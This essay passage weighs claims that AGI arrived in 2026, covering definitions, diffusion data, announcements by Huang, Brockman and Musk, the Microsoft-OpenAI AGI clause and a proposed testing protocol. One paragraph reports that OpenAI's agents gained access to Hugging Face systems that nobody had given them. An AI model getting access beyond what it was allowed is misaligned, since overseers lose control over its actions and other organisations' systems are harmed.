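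Their last argument is that people can apply the AGI label only in retrospect. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, describes the economy as much as the machine. For example, whether an AI can outdo a medical researcher depends partly on whether anyone lets it run trials on patients. A definition based on real understanding requires looking inside the system, which nobody can do reliably. Benchmarks are easy to apply, but developers can train for them without making anything useful.

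This argument works well against definitions based on economic effects but less well against Bensinger's. Chemists can compare a machine's research with a colleague's without waiting for the economy to change, though they may have to wait to see which ideas hold up. The medical example still matters, because a machine that isn't allowed to run experiments can't do a scientist's whole job, however well it reasons. A fair test has to give the machine the same permissions as a human researcher.

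### Effects without wide adoption

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies to *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view of diffusion. Its main objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about the technology they are adopting. If a hospital takes ten years to install a system, that doesn't show that the system is ordinary. The reply also disputes the comparison with personal computers, since search engines, social media and smartphones spread in years rather than decades.

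The two sides are closer on the economy than their titles suggest. The reply grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The harder disagreement is about effects that don't depend on adoption.

A cheaper way to do accounting changes little until thousands of firms use it, but a dangerous virus takes only one competent group to make. Partly for this reason, *AI is Not Normal Technology* names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Breaking a widely used cipher would also take only one attacker, which helps explain the rush towards new encryption in December 2026. AI research speeds up as soon as one leading company uses AI well, even if hospitals and law firms don't. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this last point. They write that self-improving AI could have sudden effects and that people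 should have early warning systems for it, but add that a system might be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's systems, and the agents were capable enough to get it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better controls would have stopped the agents. But how good the controls need to be depends on how capable the agents are, which is a reason to care about thresholds.

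### How far AI has spread

Figures from 2026 allow a rough test of the claim that AI adoption is slow. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to answers to the same Census question that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would use AI after another 56 months. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, though, and extending the log-odds in a straight line gives about 40 months. Both estimates fall between three and five years, which is faster than the adoption of electricity. However, two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and a yes-or-no question counts a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that depends on it.

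Reported effects on profit have spread more slowly than the use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The effect may have grown within those companies, but this figure doesn't measure its size.

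The most useful figures come from software, where AI is strongest. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to decide what is worth building, test it and persuade others to use it.

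Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy so far. But Bensinger's forecast concerns what a machine can do in science rather than how many people have bought it, so slow diffusion does not postpone the date. It does make the date easier to miss, since growth and employment might look normal for years after the first STEM-level system came into use.

### The announcements of 2026

*AGI is Here*, published in February, judges current models by what its author would have expected of AGI in 2018, which was to think, plan, achieve goals, and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. It concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 meet the first three criteria and come close enough on the fourth to count as "minimum viable AGI". Because the fourth criterion requires only an attempt, a system that tried nearly everything and failed half the time would pass, whereas Bensinger's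 productive scientist has to succeed.

In March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made his first announcement of the year that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, notes that AGI has no universally accepted definition. Huang used his own, the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. On an earnings call in August, he described the milestone as senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

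Eleven days after that call, on 6 September, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. This time he gave no definition and didn't mention the billion-dollar company. ASCII's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Huang also gives the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra and says that 400,000 more are coming online. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang's interest in selling chips is a good reason to ask for the evidence he left out, though it doesn't make him wrong.

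Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was deliberately vaguer. He wrote that the world was moving into the AGI era, whether people thought the model that qualified was "this model, the last one, or the next one". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened like that. The closest he came to a definition described a good assistant and set no level of scientific ability. It was a system that behaves as you would expect a real AI to behave, able to learn from you and adapt to your needs. He didn't mind whether it remembered things by changing its own network or by writing notes to itself.

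The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, answered both men on 10 September. Neither had named a test, so it compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra's results bore on several proposed ingredients of general intelligence, but nobody had tested it directly on others. The society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. OpenAI's fluid-flow proof came from a more capable internal system, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

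The Next Web (2026) reported that ARC Prize, whose benchmark produced Astra's most quoted score, declined to call the model AGI, and that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet.

In November, before describing his tests of Claude Fable 5.2 in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or what he calls Jagged AGI. He had used nearly the same words about o3 in 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about two hours. Because the label covers both models, it isn't much use for measuring the progress between them.

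One of Mollick's tests is close to Huang's March definition, but with a target of $20,000 instead of a billion dollars. He asked Fable to start a business that would earn at least that much in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his business students. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped before launch because he worried that customers would pay for a poor product, and he thought filling the gaps would take a few hours of human work a week.

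Elon Musk made the strongest claim on 22 November, two days after the Riemann announcement, when he wrote "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and technology accelerates beyond human control. El Cronista (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no evidence in the post, though he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before. He seems to count an AI as superintelligent if it does something no human had managed.

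Yann LeCun answered that he had just learned we had superintelligence but still no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old. Musk was impressed by one thing people find nearly impossible, while LeCun was asking for competence at everything they find easy, so both were describing the same uneven abilities. For STEM-level AGI, driving is irrelevant because plenty of excellent chemists can't drive. The comparison with a child's dexterity matters much more, since Bensinger's scientist has to operate equipment.

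### When a solved problem stops counting

People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Researchers call this the AI effect. It can make it hard to notice that a threshold has been crossed, because each achievement looks ordinary by the time anyone might consider it alongside the others.

Turing's test of conversation is the clearest recent case. Turing proposed it in 1950 because he thought "intelligent" was too vague to argue about. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then decide which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s program, 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

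For decades, passing the Turing test would have been a historic result, but when it happened it changed very few minds about AGI. In a September 2026 Stratechery interview, the interviewer remarked in passing that AI had obviously learned to talk like a human long ago, then moved on to whether it could keep learning. The AGI Society's table gives no new Turing-test score for Astra and instead cites evidence from earlier GPT models.

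Chess went through the same change more slowly. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat Deep Blue by six games to nil. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts that after the machine won the rematch in 1997, many people decided that chess had only needed brute force. Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human working with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone, although the human had stopped adding anything by around 2013.

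Some changes of test reflect honest learning rather than evasion. People thought that only a generally intelligent machine could play great chess. Deep Blue showed that a narrow one could, so they were right to stop using chess as a test. A five-minute chat also turned out to be an easy test for machines that couldn't do most jobs. But anyone can offer this explanation after every success. One way to tell learning from evasion is to check whether the critic named the next test before the machine passed the last one.

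Marcus does better by that rule than his critics allow. He and Brundage published the ten tasks at the end of 2024, before the definition he helped to write appeared, so he can't have invented them to exclude Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that he switched to the tasks from that definition, which was based on a well-educated adult, when Huang made his claim. Forrester's stronger complaint is that some of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. One is to write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, which hardly any well-educated adult could do.

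Developers also get used to progress. Brockman recalled that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the old one. By late 2022 they thought so little of GPT-3.5 that the enormous success of ChatGPT, which ran on it, surprised him. The people best placed to notice a threshold may therefore already be thinking about the next model when the current one crosses it.

### What researchers and investors believe

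Specialists disagree about whether AGI already exists. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers thought it did, though they may not all have meant the same thing by AGI. Online reactions are a worse guide. In the discussion of *AGI is Here*, its author said that most readers seemed to agree with him, and one reader replied that he disagreed completely but hadn't seen the point of saying so.

Investors have more reason to be careful. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that when markets opened after Huang's September post, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Investors seem to have treated Astra as good news for OpenAI's partners in particular.

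Share prices are hard to interpret because they also depend on competition and risk. The economist Basil Halperin prefers real interest rates, the return on government bonds after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates. If investors expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would rise close to 10%.

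They are nowhere near that. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres. In a survey he helped to run, most people, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a point to growth. By his own rule, that expectation would explain about half a point of the rise in rates. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term bond yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a point, on average, around major model releases. He interprets this as disappointment. But Roytburg reports Halperin's suggestion that fear of AI could also lower yields, by driving investors into government bonds.

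Bond markets can show that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon, but not whether a machine can do chemistry. Investors who believed it could, but agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI spreads slowly through the economy, would leave real rates roughly where they are.

### A contract that needed an answer

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI required somebody to decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and got the right to sell its "pre-AGI" technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from that point. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract, and by 2023 the two companies had reportedly agreed on the $100 billion profit test.

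Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it would declare AGI early to escape its obligations. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe a test for AGI.

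The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) published new terms under which its payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention the panel, which apparently never judged a claim. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the AGI clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

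OpenAI and Microsoft, with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, therefore replaced the definition of AGI with fixed dates. Before April, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have started a verification process that Microsoft had strong reason to contest. After the change, Brockman's September announcement of the AGI era created no obligations for either company.

### Judging a claim of arrival

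A panel could still judge whether the threshold has been crossed if it settled the rules first. The year-long blind comparison of research projects suggested earlier is a good starting point. The organisers should publish the definition, the budget, the human comparison group and the pass mark before anyone runs the system. That would stop companies from changing the definition later and critics from adding new tasks.

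They also need enough projects. Suppose the judges compare pairs of projects, one by the machine and one by a researcher in the top 5% of the field, and prefer the machine's half the time. With 30 pairs, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 32%. With 100 pairs, the margin is about 10 points. A single spectacular discovery is much weaker evidence of whether a machine can do the job year after year.

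Working laboratories should supply the problems from research they haven't published, as Kirgis and colleagues did with machine learning papers. They must not have discussed the work with the model beforehand, or the result could be as ambiguous as it was for Claude's enzyme. Some projects should require the system to find its own question.

Somebody has to log all the human help, including every prompt and correction, as well as the failed attempts and the computing cost. It would be even better to run the same problems three ways: with an expert alone, an expert using the AI, and the AI directing technicians who only follow instructions. An AI that does well only beside an expert is a superb tool but not yet a scientist. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much Alpöge contributed to the Riemann proof.

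Outsiders then need to repeat the work, not just check the answer. Dozens of people have confirmed that the Riemann proof is correct, but nobody has given the same model to another number theorist and watched it make a comparable discovery. Testers should also try several set-ups before they conclude that a system can't do something, because Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it.

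Bensinger's wording requires only one hard science. A test covering several, such as chemistry, biology and experimental physics, is stricter, but it prevents a system from passing only because it does well in one field where answers are easy to check. The test in each field should include real experiments, and systems that direct technicians should be judged separately from systems that operate the equipment themselves.

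None of the best-known claims of autumn 2026 meets all these conditions:

| Condition | Huang on GPT-6 Astra | Mollick on Claude Fable 5.2 | Musk on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition fixed beforehand | No | Stated in the same post as the verdict | No |
| Problems without published answers | In one benchmark | Yes, but few of them | Yes, one famous problem |
| Human help logged | No research project to log | Described, not fully logged | No, the prompts are private |
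| Outside replication | ARC Prize ran its own benchmark | No | Of the proof, not of the discovery |
| Several sciences | Test questions only | One social science | Mathematics only |
| Physical experiments | No | No | No |

A proper trial would be slow. If a STEM-level system first worked in January 2029, and the trial took a year of research and two years of waiting to see which ideas held up, the panel would reach its verdict in January 2032. It should then date the crossing to 2029, when the system first worked, and not to the day it announced the verdict.

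People who have to take precautions can't wait that long. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double nine times between the first STEM-level system and the panel's verdict, and the system being judged would be long out of date. A commenter under *AGI is Here* passes on an analogy from Toby Ord about friends who hike up a mountain into cloud. They may never agree on when they entered it, but at some point they need to rope themselves together. A government can similarly act without agreement on when the threshold was crossed if it ties each safeguard to a particular ability that testers can check within weeks, such as breaking into computer systems or running most of a company's AI research.
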